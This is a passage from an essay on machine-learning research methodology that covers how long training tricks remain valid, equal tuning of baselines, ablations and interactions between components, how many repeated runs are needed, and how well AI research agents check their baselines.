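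The 19-year bound doesn't apply to the six surviving principles in the table, because the list also contained two that failed. Leaving out those two after seeing the results would mean selecting principles because they survived.

### How an audit can mislead

Something similar happens when an auditor picks a list that people still read. The 1998 book *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* contains a well-known chapter of advice by Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), *Efficient Backprop*. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College that draw on the book include seven tricks suitable for an audit:

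- Researchers still shuffle the examples and still scale starting weights by the number of inputs.
- They have changed two others. Centring the inputs has largely given way to normalizing signals inside the network, and optimisers such as Adam now do the work of giving each weight its own learning rate.
- They have mostly dropped a specially scaled tanh unit, target values set slightly inside the unit's extremes, and the practice of showing high-error examples more often.

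Two survivors out of seven after 28 years imply a half-life of about 15 years, twice the figure for the 2012 bets. The difference probably arose because a teacher had already picked out the tricks worth passing on, rather than because neural network tricks aged more slowly in the earlier period. Bengio was also somewhat selective in 2012, and two of that list's three surviving bets, shuffling and scaled starting weights, were already in the 1998 book. To avoid this bias, an auditor could fix the choice of lists in advance, for example by taking every tutorial from one 2012 conference, including those that nobody has cited since.

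Vague rules cause the opposite problem because they can't fail. Bengio also wrote that typical learning rates lie between 0.000001 and 1. The current value of 0.0003 is inside that range, so an auditor could count this advice as having lasted, but a range spanning six orders of magnitude was always unlikely to miss. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) tells readers to "become one with the data", and no experiment could show that this advice had expired. An auditor should only count rules whose failure they can define in advance.

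Old ideas also come back under new names. Researchers dropped Bengio's advice to pre-train a network one layer at a time, but if the auditor words it as "learn from unlabelled data first, then fine-tune on the task", it describes how developers build most language models today. Marking it as kept would raise the half-life of the bets from 7.5 to nearly 10 years. The 1998 trick of moving targets inward from the extremes resembles label smoothing, a later method that trains a classifier towards, say, 90% confidence instead of 100%. Because the wording of a rule affects how long it seems to last, the auditor should settle the wording before checking the outcome.

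The newer lists are too recent for a count of what has lasted to show much. Karpathy's recipe, now seven years old, advises getting a simple baseline running first, adding complexity one piece at a time, and testing whether the network can overfit a single batch. All of this remains standard, as does one of the recipe's bets, starting with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003. University of Illinois lecture slides quote Karpathy's preference for this setup, and Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate in 2026 with AdamW, a close variant of Adam.

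*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Google researchers, recommends choosing a batch size that keeps the chips busy and retuning the other settings whenever the batch size changes. Nothing has overturned that advice, but three years is a short test. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is barely a year old. One of its writers, posting as lewtun, expects it to stay relevant for as long as the transformer does. That prediction ties the whole book to one architecture, although the book's advice to choose a baseline and reduce the risk of each change could well outlast the transformer.

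To avoid hindsight bias, an auditor could record now which tips in the 2025 playbook they expect to still hold in 2031, and why. Developers who train models to judge research use a similar safeguard when they test those models on papers published later than the ones used in training.

### What happened to newly published tricks

Guides mostly contain tips that had already earned some trust, so to find out how new proposals do, researchers have to test many of them under the same conditions. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared each with a nearly standard transformer of 223 million parameters. They used the same training settings throughout and usually kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation about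 equal. They trained each model on web text and then on three language tasks, and measured translation from English to German in a separate test.

Most of the changes didn't help. Many of those that did were small, such as the gated units SwiGLU and GeGLU, or RMSNorm, a simpler way of normalizing signals. Others added parameters or computation, such as mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of many sub-networks. Several of the successful changes had come from the codebase the team used, which suggests that some published gains depend on implementation details.

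To check that its comparison was fair, the team wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the team's versions were correct. It also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed disappointingly. Two beat the design's first result, but none matched the standard transformer. This was only one design, though, and the shared settings already suited the standard transformer, so careful tuning might have made some of the other changes competitive. Narang and colleagues thought that a truly useful change should work without such tuning.

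A controlled re-test in 2021 identified at least two design choices that lasted, which publication alone could not do. Five years later, SwiGLU and RMSNorm are part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on 19 changes, mostly newer ones, scoring each model on 12 language benchmarks. At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes scored above the normal variation between baseline runs, but with 19 comparisons, some are likely to do so by chance. Only two passed a stricter threshold that accounts for this. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. That left Softpick, which sets the smaller attention weights to exactly zero.

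All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size beat the baseline there, but their ranking changed, and the one that had ranked seventh came first. Testing on a small model therefore helped predict whether a change would work, but was little help in predicting which would work best. The larger baseline was a single run, so bad luck in that run could have made all seven changes look somewhat better than they were.

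These tests also show a weakness in the half-life formula, which assumes that every rule was true when written. Many published tricks apparently never worked outside their original setting. A count that starts with new papers would therefore show a large early loss and then a slower decline among the surviving tricks, while a count that starts with textbooks would show only the slower decline.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

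The NanoGPT speedrun provides a more detailed history of tricks that worked, at least in one setting. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible, on fixed data and eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists each record, its date and what changed. The record time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.9 minutes in January 2025. It stayed near three minutes until July, then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

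AI systems now hold some of the records. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that coding agents had beaten the human baseline in a related contest for optimisers. After about 10,000 runs, the agents reached the target in 2,930 training steps, compared with 2,990 for the baseline. In June, a post collected by Backlist (2026) credited an AI system from the company Recursive with cutting the main record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

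Contestants replaced particular settings much faster than components. They doubled the learning rate in November 2024, halved a cap on the model's output scores in January 2025, and later that month changed the final learning rate and reduced the batch size. But rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word positions, added in June 2024) and the Muon optimizer (added that October) were still in the code in mid-2025. Similarly, the numerical defaults in the 2012 list all expired, but scaled starting weights survived. A year is a short period, though, and contestants have little reason to remove a component unless that saves time.

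Dates in the contest also make ideas look newer than they are. QK-Norm, which rescales signals inside the attention step, entered the record in October 2024, four years after its publication. Progress looks extremely fast when measured from the start of the contest. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* instead spreads the gains over the period since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, and finds that efficiency at fixed size and data improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year. It attributes the largest share of the contest's gains to changes in architecture.

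Some of the tricks probably work only at this scale. Jordan expects this of tricks that impose extra structure on the network, including the cap on output scores. But a scaled-up version of the October 2024 code matched the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on a reasoning benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier replication. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many improvements to nanochat, Karpathy's small language model project, came from the speedrun. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the contest's QK-Norm improved scores at both sizes, although its gain at 1.2 billion parameters did not meet the stricter threshold. The published method behind the contest's "value embeddings" made no detectable difference.

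### Whether principles of method change too

Two of Bengio's eight principles did not fully hold up. Philosophers of science argued in the 1980s about whether any principle of method is permanent. In *Science and Values* (1984), Larry Laudan held that scientists revise their methods as they learn more about the world, just as they revise their theories. On this view, a rule of method is advice about how to reach a goal ("if you want reliable results, do this"), and whether the advice is good depends on facts that scientists may not yet know.

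Laudan's example was drug trials. Early trials compared patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Researchers then learned that people often report feeling better because they believe they are receiving treatment, so they began giving the comparison group a dummy pill. Later they learned that doctors' expectations can also affect how they treat and assess patients, so they began hiding from doctors, too, which patients were getting the drug. Each older rule had seemed adequate until someone discovered another source of error.

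John Worrall replied in "The Value of a Fixed Methodology" (1988) that the underlying principle had never changed. Researchers had always had reason to test a hypothesis against plausible rival explanations, and they learned that patients' beliefs and doctors' expectations were among them. Worrall also argued that some principles must stay fixed, because otherwise nobody could say that double-blind trials are better than the older kind, only that they are different.

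Laudan answered that a principle can be open to revision even if it has not changed so far, and that one can judge a change of method by whether it serves the aims of research better. But that judgment requires a rule for learning from results. In a 1987 article, Laudan accepted a rule that, in effect, scientists should expect methods that have worked better than their rivals to keep doing so. This is close to Lenat's assumption that hindsight helps because the world changes slowly. Every half-life estimate also depends on Laudan's rule, so an audit of old advice can hardly show that the rule has expired.

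In 2012 Bengio wrote that the random seed usually has only a slight effect on results and that researchers could mostly ignore it. Zhao and colleagues found that any gain below about half a percentage point on their benchmarks was within the variation between seeds, and that seven of the 19 changes they tested made no detectable difference beyond that variation. Seeds may matter no more than they used to, but researchers now compare much smaller improvements, which luck could plausibly explain.

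The choice of what to measure has changed in a similar way. Narang and colleagues found that a model's error on web text predicted its later performance fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for one set of language tasks. Zhao and colleagues found an exception, a replacement for the usual attention calculation that raised the error by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark score by 16 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues kept all four of the 2021 recommendations from Narang and colleagues, which included testing on varied tasks and reporting the spread between runs. They added three more: measure the baseline's noise with several seeds, use benchmark tasks to judge changes to attention, and check that a gain holds at a larger size.

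Laudan's account fits these working rules, which change as researchers discover new ways to fool themselves, while Worrall's fits the principle behind them, which rests on the logic of comparison and has not changed. The principle is more likely to be permanent, but it gives much less guidance. In 2021, knowing it would not have been enough to predict that a model could come within 3% of the baseline's error and still do far worse on real tasks. An AI researcher that knew only the principle would have to discover such problems itself, and one that knew only the current checks would have no reason to look for new problems.

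## Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

Researchers usually spend more time tuning their own method than the baseline, often without meaning to. The extra tuning can create an apparent gain by itself, as in the earlier example of 50 trials against 5. Tuning both methods equally hard fixes this, but researchers still have to decide what "equally hard" means.

### A fair comparison, step by step

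Suppose a team has a new optimizer and wants to know whether it trains language models better than AdamW. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Choose which settings of each method to search, and over what ranges. The ranges should be equally generous, but they need not be the same. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so fixing one value for both would handicap one of them.
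2. Give both methods the same number of trials and the same search procedure.
3. Train both on the same data with the same stopping rule, and compare them only at the end. Wen and colleagues saw optimizers change places late in training, as the learning rate fell.
4. If the team had to rewrite the baseline's code, check that its version reaches the published score. If it falls well short, look for a bug or a missing setting before comparing anything.
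5. Rerun the best configuration of each method from new random seeds, and report the number of trials along with the scores.

Giving each method the same number of trials favours the one with fewer settings, since twenty trials can cover two settings well but six only thinly. Tuning each method until further tuning stops helping takes more compute, but it makes the result depend less on where the researcher happened to stop. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) did this in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. A method that needs far more trials to reach its best score also has a drawback for its users, and Melis and colleagues argue that researchers should report when a method adds many settings or works only in a narrow range of them.

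### What a search is worth by itself

Suppose *n* runs are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve. All *n* scores fall below a level *x* with probability Φ(*x*)^*n*, where Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. The expected best score is therefore

E = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*,

where φ(*x*) is the height of the curve. In standard deviations above the average, this gives:

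| Number of runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the standard deviation of scores across runs is half a percentage point, a team that compares its best of 100 runs with a single run of an equally good baseline will show an average gain of about 1.25 points. With 50 runs against 5, the average gain is about 0.54 points. The first few baseline runs reduce this false gain the most. Against 100 runs of the new method, raising the baseline's budget from one run to ten removes about 60% of it.

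Roughly the same arithmetic applies when scores differ because some settings suit the method better than others. Real scores usually have a ceiling, though, so the gain levels off sooner than in the table. When the team reruns its winner, a lucky score falls back, but a score that came from good settings stays high. The gain from good settings is real, but the baseline might have gained as much from the same search, so repeated runs can't replace equal tuning.

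Melis and colleagues measured how much of their tuned scores came from luck by retraining their best configurations from new random starting weights. Tuning one of their models took about 1,500 trials, but the tuner's best scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. That is roughly the gap expected from picking the best of four equally good runs. Most of the 1,500 trials presumably used worse settings and had little chance of getting the best score by luck, so most of the improvement from tuning was real.

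### Re-testing recurrent networks in 2017

Melis and colleagues tuned three kinds of recurrent network for language modelling. The oldest, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997. The recurrent highway network had recently set records, and the third, NAS, came from an automated search. An automatic tuner adjusted six or seven settings for each design, including the learning rate and several dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training). All three had the same number of parameters.

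The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models of 24 to 28 million parameters. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published score | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
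| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Even with only 10 million parameters, it reached 59.6, better than the 62.4 originally reported for a NAS model with 54 million. Melis and colleagues judged a gap of 1.0 on this test to be reliable, and the LSTM's lead over NAS was 1.4. In parallel, Merity and colleagues reached 57.3 with an LSTM of the same size.

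The two newer designs gained less from tuning, probably because their creators had already tuned them. Melis and colleagues considered this earlier tuning nearly unavoidable, since people constantly adjust a method while developing it. They also could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. On a third dataset, made of individual characters, the three designs performed almost equally well.

Reusing settings from another dataset was a poor substitute for tuning. An LSTM with the best settings from the Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large. After tuning on Wikitext-2, the same design scored 65.9. The recurrent highway network scored 75.6 on this dataset and NAS scored 69.8, so a team that had tuned only the new designs on it would have ranked the LSTM last instead of first.

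Similar re-tests followed in other fields. Lucic and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2019) studied recommender systems, and Musgrave and colleagues (2020) studied metric learning, in which a network learns to measure how similar two items are. In each field, much of the reported progress disappeared under comparable tuning.

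Transformers soon replaced all three recurrent designs, so the finding that LSTMs were best is now mostly of historical interest, but the procedure that produced it is still in use.

### Re-testing optimizers in 2025

By 2025 researchers had published many optimizers that they said trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, and one that they said was three times as fast. Few developers of large models had adopted any of them. Wen and colleagues suspected that the AdamW baselines were weak. Several of the papers used AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A claimed twofold speedup could therefore come entirely from a poorly tuned learning rate in the baseline.

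Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper, then tried a grid of values for one setting at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss (the error on held-out text) by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped.

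To measure speed, the team fitted a curve showing how AdamW's loss falls as it trains on more text, then used the curve to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match each rival's loss. If AdamW needs 1.4 times as much text as the rival, the rival's speedup is 1.4.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW baseline. The best were Muon, Soap and others that multiply each correction by a matrix instead of rescaling it separately for every weight. They were roughly 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size the gain no longer showed up on benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98. These speedups also compare how much text each optimizer needed, not how long it took. The matrix-based optimizers need up to 10% more computing per step, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold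 speedup.

Soap's creators tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. But equal tuning doesn't help much if the setup favours one method. Sophia's creators also tuned the baseline's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW worked best at a much lower learning rate in that code than it does with shuffled text. Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models of under 500 million parameters.

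In a similar comparison in 2025, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars, which refines AdamW's way of averaging corrections, beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues say batch size was probably the main cause. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), where each correction is noisy and extra averaging helps. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000, which suited their larger set of chips, and also searched higher learning rates. Both groups tried to be fair, so even a fair comparison may only show which method is best on a particular kind of hardware.

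In a 2021 re-test of earlier optimizers, Schmidt and colleagues found that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. Wen and colleagues conclude that fair tuning is still the exception in optimizer research. Human researchers have known for years that baselines need fair tuning but don't reliably do it, so an AI system that learns from their papers may pick up both the rule and the habit of neglecting it.

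### Whether AI agents check their baselines

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Four agents tried each paper once, with a fixed amount of compute. Some papers came with code, data and trained weights, some without the weights, and some without code. A separate language model then read the logs and traced each reported number back to the run that produced it. It agreed fairly well with human graders (F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

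The agents reproduced 73 of 400 results. The best agent for each group of papers succeeded on 41% of those with everything released, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. The most common mistake, which was the main fault in 63 runs, was that the agent wrote its own version of all or part of the method and never checked it against any number in the paper. This amounts to skipping step 4.

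In one of these runs, the MiniMax-M2.7 agent rebuilt a classification method and the paper's baseline. The paper reported 61.4% accuracy for the baseline and 65.9% for the full method. The agent's baseline reached 54.21%. The agent listed both baseline figures side by side in its notes, which was enough to see that something was wrong, but it kept building. Its best version of the full method reached 40.82%, well below its own baseline.

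Lack of computing power doesn't explain this, since failed runs used an average of 29% of their allowance. The two agents that reproduced the most results made the mistake 20 times in 200 runs, compared with 43 in 200 for the other two. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using much computing power on it. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best current systems may well do better.

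Matching the new method's score isn't enough either. One paper in the set proposed a change to how a language model normalizes its signals, and reported a perplexity of 25.76 against 26.73 for the baseline. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent found that a renamed option in the released code had switched the new method off. After fixing this, it got 24.93 for the new method and 25.07 for the baseline. The run counted as a successful reproduction because the target was the new method's score. But the baseline had improved twice as much as the new method, shrinking the gap from 0.97 to 0.14. Part of that change may be luck, since there was only one run of each. Still, anyone deciding whether to adopt the method would care mostly about the gap.

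### ScientistTwo and its integrity audit

Some AI systems now try to improve on published results, not just reproduce them. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) describes a Google system that takes a recent conference paper, looks for weaknesses in its method, and proposes and tests replacements. It beat the published result on 86 of 107 papers, with a median gain of 7.7% and an average of 25.2%.

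The system has one agent reproduce the baseline on part of the benchmark, and no other agent reviews or refines that work. But a promising new idea gets several rounds of engineering, which can include tuning its settings. The system then picks the successful idea with the best score on the full benchmark. It tries to improve that idea after ablation studies and again after simulated peer review, keeping a change only if the results improve. Each of these choices takes the highest score from several attempts, as in the best-of-*n* table.

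In ScientistTwo's favour, its ideas on the full benchmark have to beat the published score, not just the agent's quick reproduction. The published method was itself new in its own paper, so its creators probably tuned it with some care. But Nam and colleagues also report results for AutoSOTA, a system that mostly adjusts the settings and code of an existing method. On the 33 NeurIPS 2025 papers that both systems improved, the median gain was 3.7% for AutoSOTA and 7.0% for ScientistTwo. On four ICLR 2026 papers, AutoSOTA gained more, 5.0% against 2.2%, and none of its changes there added a new algorithmic component.

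Nam and colleagues attribute ScientistTwo's overall lead to its more original ideas. The comparison also suggests that many of the published methods could be improved by tuning alone, and that on the NeurIPS papers, tuning could account for roughly half of ScientistTwo's typical gain. That estimate is rough because AutoSOTA also keeps its best result and may benefit from luck. One experiment, however, suggests a smaller role for tuning. Nam and colleagues had ScientistTwo improve a method for splitting text into tokens, then improve its own result twice. Although the later baselines had already been through its engineering rounds, the gains fell only from 10.9% to 9.6% and then 8.2%.

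ScientistTwo's papers go through an integrity audit that Google researchers first described in *ScientistOne* (2026). It has four parts:

- It reruns the code to see whether the reported scores come out again.
- It looks for solutions that break the rules of the task.
- It confirms that the cited references exist.
- It compares the written method with the code.

None of these covers how hard the system tuned the baseline. A badly tuned baseline passes the audit because rerunning it gives the same low score.

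The audit does catch serious faults. Among papers from five automated systems, it confirmed the scores in only 5 of 12 by The AI Scientist-v2, compared with all 12 by ScientistOne. In the final test of ScientistTwo, all 49 papers passed every part of the audit, and Nam and colleagues call the results "fully verified and reproducible" on the project's website. But as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) argues, such checks establish only that a paper's code, data and text agree with one another, and can't guarantee that a result is right.

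Human reviewers may not catch the problem either. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers by people, on a scale where 3.0 means equal. They gave ScientistTwo 3.5 for its choice of baselines and benchmarks, its highest score. Readers can see which baselines a paper includes, but usually not how many trials each one got.

### Whether anyone can afford it

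The main objection to equal tuning is the compute it takes. Melis and colleagues needed thousands of trials on small datasets, and warned that equally careful tuning would take much more compute in machine translation. Nobody could train a frontier language model a thousand times to tune a baseline.

But equal tuning doesn't have to be extensive. If a team can run only five trials of the new method, the baseline needs only five too. ScientistTwo, which costs about $3,765 per paper, could improve its comparison at little expense by entering the unchanged baseline as one of the candidate ideas, so that the baseline gets the same rounds of engineering as the others. This wouldn't correct for choosing the best of many ideas, but it would show how much tuning alone can achieve.

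For larger models, Wen and colleagues tuned small models and extrapolated. Most settings either hardly affected the result or had the same best value at every size. Only the learning rate needed retuning for Muon as models grew, compared with four settings for AdamW. The team fitted a formula for how the best values change with model size and amount of text, and used it to predict settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They then ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss the search found.

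The savings are large because the compute for a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text. Wen and colleagues' standard run uses 20 tokens per parameter, so its compute grows roughly with the square of the model's size. A team could run about 85 trials at 130 million parameters with the compute for one run at 1.2 billion.

Equal tuning budgets can also be unfair to the new method. A standard method's default settings are often close to the best because other people have tuned it for years. If both methods get five trials, the new one may score worse only because nobody has found good settings for it yet. Researchers can avoid this by tuning both methods until their scores stop improving, which takes more compute. They can also give the new method more trials, provided they first confirm that extra trials no longer help the old one.

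Extrapolation is harder to trust at the sizes that matter most commercially. Wen and colleagues trained nothing larger than 1.2 billion parameters. Their fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion, yet Kimi K2's developers chose a variant of Muon for their far larger model. The curves may not hold at that scale, the variant may behave differently, or the developers may have had other reasons. Finding out would take a tuned comparison at full size, which few organisations can afford.

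## Ablations, repeated runs and changing one thing at a time

When both methods are tuned equally, comparing them shows whether the new one beats the old one. But most new methods combine several changes, and finding out which of them produced the gain takes an ablation. If the gain is small, it also takes repeated runs, because two runs of the same program can differ by as much as the gain.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that machine-learning papers often proposed many changes at once without proper ablations, so readers could not tell which change had helped. Sometimes one change accounted for the whole improvement, and sometimes the cause was better tuning. They cited the re-test of LSTMs by Melis and colleagues as an example of the latter.

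### Taking a method apart

A researcher can start from the complete method, remove one component at a time, and measure how far the score falls, or start from the baseline, add the components one by one, and record each gain. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes both designs and a third, which replaces a component with a simpler standard one. A team with a custom loss function, for example, could swap in an ordinary one. This tests whether the component's particular design helps, beyond the benefit of having any component there.

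When an ablation removes one component, everything else has to stay the same. *NanoResearch* (2026) describes an AI research system that stores advice like this as written "skills". Its ablation skill fixes the data, optimizer, training schedule and evaluation script. If removing a component makes the model much smaller, the skill also calls for a control that makes up the lost parameters, since the score might fall only because the model shrank. The reduced versions also need their own tuning, because settings that suit the full method may work poorly without the removed part.

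When components are added one by one, the gain measured for each can depend on the order. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a draft table in which a baseline scores 61.2%, adding module A raises the score to 66.2%, then module B to 67.2% and module C to 67.7%. The table does not establish its intended conclusion, that A gives the largest gain, because A was added first and no row tests B or C alone. If all three modules fix the same problem, whichever was added first would have shown most of the gain.

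### An example in which removing one component misleads

A simple search engine ranks documents partly by how often they contain the query's words. Two common adjustments limit how much a document gains by repeating a word. Damping replaces a count of *n* with 1 + log *n*. Binary counting treats every count above zero as 1.

In *WhatWorkedBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured all four combinations on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

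| | No damping | Damping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counts | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Binary counts | 0.544 | 0.544 |

A team whose system uses both adjustments starts with a score of 0.544. When it removes damping, the score stays at 0.544, so the team concludes that damping is useless. When it puts damping back and removes binary counting, the score rises to 0.629, so the team concludes that binary counting is harmful. If it acts on both conclusions and removes both adjustments, the score falls to 0.384, the worst of the four.

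Each test was correct about the change it made. Damping does nothing when binary counting is on, because every count is then 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Without binary counting, damping adds 0.245. Adding the components one at a time would not have solved the problem either, because the measured effect depends on the order. Binary counting gains 0.160 if added first and loses about 0.085 if added second.

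The size of the interaction is the score with both components, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither:

0.544 − 0.544 − 0.629 + 0.384 = −0.245.

When this figure is zero, the two effects simply add up, and removing components gives the same answer as adding them.

Ning and colleagues looked for similar reversals in 30 datasets, covering tasks such as classification, forecasting and image restoration. In 20 of them, at least one component helped in some configurations and hurt in others, with both effects exceeding 5% of the range of scores. The tasks were small enough to run on ordinary processors, and each score came from one fixed random seed, so some reversals may be partly due to chance. The rate may not hold for large language models, but the result suggests that interactions between components aren't rare.

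### Factorial designs and prerequisites

A factorial design tests every combination of components, as in the table above. With *k* components that can each be on or off, there are 2^*k* combinations, so 4 components give 16 combinations and 10 give 1,024.

Researchers can often run a well-chosen fraction of the combinations instead of all of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four components that used 8 of the 16 combinations: none of the components, all four, and the six possible pairs. This design separates each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs, but it can't separate all the pair interactions from each other. For instance, it can't distinguish the interaction between the first two components from the interaction between the last two.

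Some components make sense only if another is present. For example, a new training objective may need a new data representation that may not improve the score by itself. Removing the representation would break the objective, and rejecting it for lack of a gain would leave the objective untested. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that records such dependencies. The agent checks whether the representation has the property that the objective needs, then compares representation plus objective with representation alone. If two components work only together, the agent tests and credits them as a pair.

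On 36 programming and model-building tasks, DAGLoop scored an average of 0.646, compared with 0.583 for a standard agent using the same language model. It did better on 19 tasks and worse on 10. Wang and colleagues reported one selected result per task for DAGLoop, which may overstate its performance. DAGLoop differs from the standard agent in its planning, reviewing and memory as well as its ablations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Running DAGLoop without its method of ablation would show how much that method contributes.

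The NanoResearch skill, by contrast, forbids combining several changes in one ablation, because the researcher could not then attribute the result to any one of them. This reasoning holds when the effects of the changes are additive. In the search engine, the rule would prevent the only test that reveals the problem, which is removing both adjustments together. An agent that knows the reason for the rule may recognize cases like this, where it should break the rule.

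### How many runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' averages looked like the results of different algorithms. Five runs per group were too few to show that both groups came from the same algorithm.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the score across runs and *d* the true effect measured in standard deviations. With *n* runs in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

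*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*².

| True effect, in standard deviations | Runs per arm | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 502 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula gives slightly too few runs for the smallest samples, because it assumes that *σ* is known.

For paired runs, Krishnamachari's formula is 8 divided by the square of the effect, with the effect measured in standard deviations of the difference within a pair. If the two runs in a pair are independent, this gives the same number as the formula above. Pairing saves runs only if both runs share some of their random variation, for example because they see the same data in the same order. Two different architectures started from the same seed may share very little of it.

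What counts as a run also matters. Krishnamachari warns against treating a million measurements from one simulation as a million observations. Likewise, scoring one trained model on 10,000 test questions measures that model precisely but doesn't show how much the score would change if the team trained it again.

A factorial design uses runs efficiently. Testing two components with 8 runs of each combination takes 32 runs, 16 with each component and 16 without it. The interaction is harder to measure because it depends on four averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of one standard deviation takes about 32 runs per combination, or 128 in all.

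### When each run is expensive

If scores have a standard deviation of half a percentage point between runs, a change that improves the score by a quarter of a point has an effect size of 0.5, and establishing it takes 126 runs. At $10,000 a run, testing that one change costs $1.26 million, which is too expensive to do for every idea.

Developers have several cheaper options:

- They can test on smaller models. Because compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size, 126 runs at a tenth of the size take about as much as 1.3 full-size ones.
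- They can measure the noise once, by repeating the baseline, and then pursue only large effects. With the noise known, one run per arm will usually detect an effect of four standard deviations, and three runs an effect of about 2.3.
- They can test changes in a bundle. If ten changes are each worth a quarter of a standard deviation and their effects add up, the bundle is worth 2.5, which takes only 3 runs per arm to detect. Testing each change separately would take 251 per arm.

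The third option explains why a sensible team might release a recipe without knowing which of its ingredients matter. The team learns reliably that the new recipe is better, but may carry useless or harmful parts into the next model. A loop such as Karpathy's *autoresearch*, which keeps a change whenever the metric improves, has a worse version of this problem, because a change that does nothing will beat a single fresh run of the baseline half the time.

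All three options replace a compute-intensive measurement with an assumption. Depending on the option, the assumption is that small models behave like large ones, that the noise is the same for the new method as for the baseline, or that the effects are additive.

### The practice lasts longer than its findings

The advice to ablate each addition should stay useful whatever architectures come next, because it depends on the logic of comparison. A result such as "this component adds two points" describes one model, trained on one dataset at one scale, with particular other components in place. Krishnamachari similarly notes that a clean ablation shows what a component contributes on one benchmark but does not establish that it would help on another. The same limit applies to scale, since Zhao and colleagues could have repeated their smaller test a hundred times without learning that HybridNorm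 would fail to train at 3 billion parameters.

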